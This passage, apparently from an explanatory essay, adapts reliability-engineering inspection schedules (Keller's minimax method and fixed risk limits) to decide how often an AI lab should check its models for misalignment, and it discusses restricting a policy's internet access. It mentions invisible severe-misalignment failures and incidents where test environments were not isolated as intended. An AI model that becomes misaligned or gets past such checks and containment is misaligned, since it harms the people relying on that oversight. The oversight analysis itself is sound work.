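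These figures assume perfect checks. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extends Keller's method to checks that are imperfect or take time.

The lab can use the method without knowing the failure rate, but it still needs to know the weekly loss. With the values in the table above, the lab would need from 9 to 120 checks in 26 weeks. Applying minimax reasoning to the loss as well doesn't help, because with no upper limit on the harm, the worst case always justifies more checking.

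Another method instead sets a fixed risk limit and schedules inspections to meet it. Nechval and colleagues propose this for aircraft parts when the costs of inspection and undetected failure are hard to quantify. After each inspection that finds no crack, they schedule the next so that the chance of a crack appearing in between is a set figure, such as 5%. Nakagawa (1980) similarly proposes checking a standby generator often enough to cap the probability that it has failed when someone needs it.

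At the running example's failure rate, a 5% limit means a check about every two weeks. But if the lab's only evidence is three failures in 120 weeks, the interval could be anything from five days to ten weeks. Nechval and colleagues account for this kind of uncertainty and set inspection intervals from as few as five fatigue tests, but their method still requires having seen parts crack. A lab may have records of reward models losing agreement but none of the failures that lead to severe misalignment, and the two kinds of failure may happen at very different rates.

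So a lab needs to know the loss to use Keller's schedule and the failure rate to use a risk limit, and for severe misalignment it may know neither. A risk limit is easier to adopt because managers can set it openly and revise it as evidence comes in, but it covers only the failures that the check can find.

A lab can also reduce the harm a failure could do, for instance by restricting what the policy can access. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If restrictions lower the weekly chance of the $1 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from invisible failures falls from about $68,000 a week to $10,000, and the lab can run its usual check every 2.5 weeks instead of every week.
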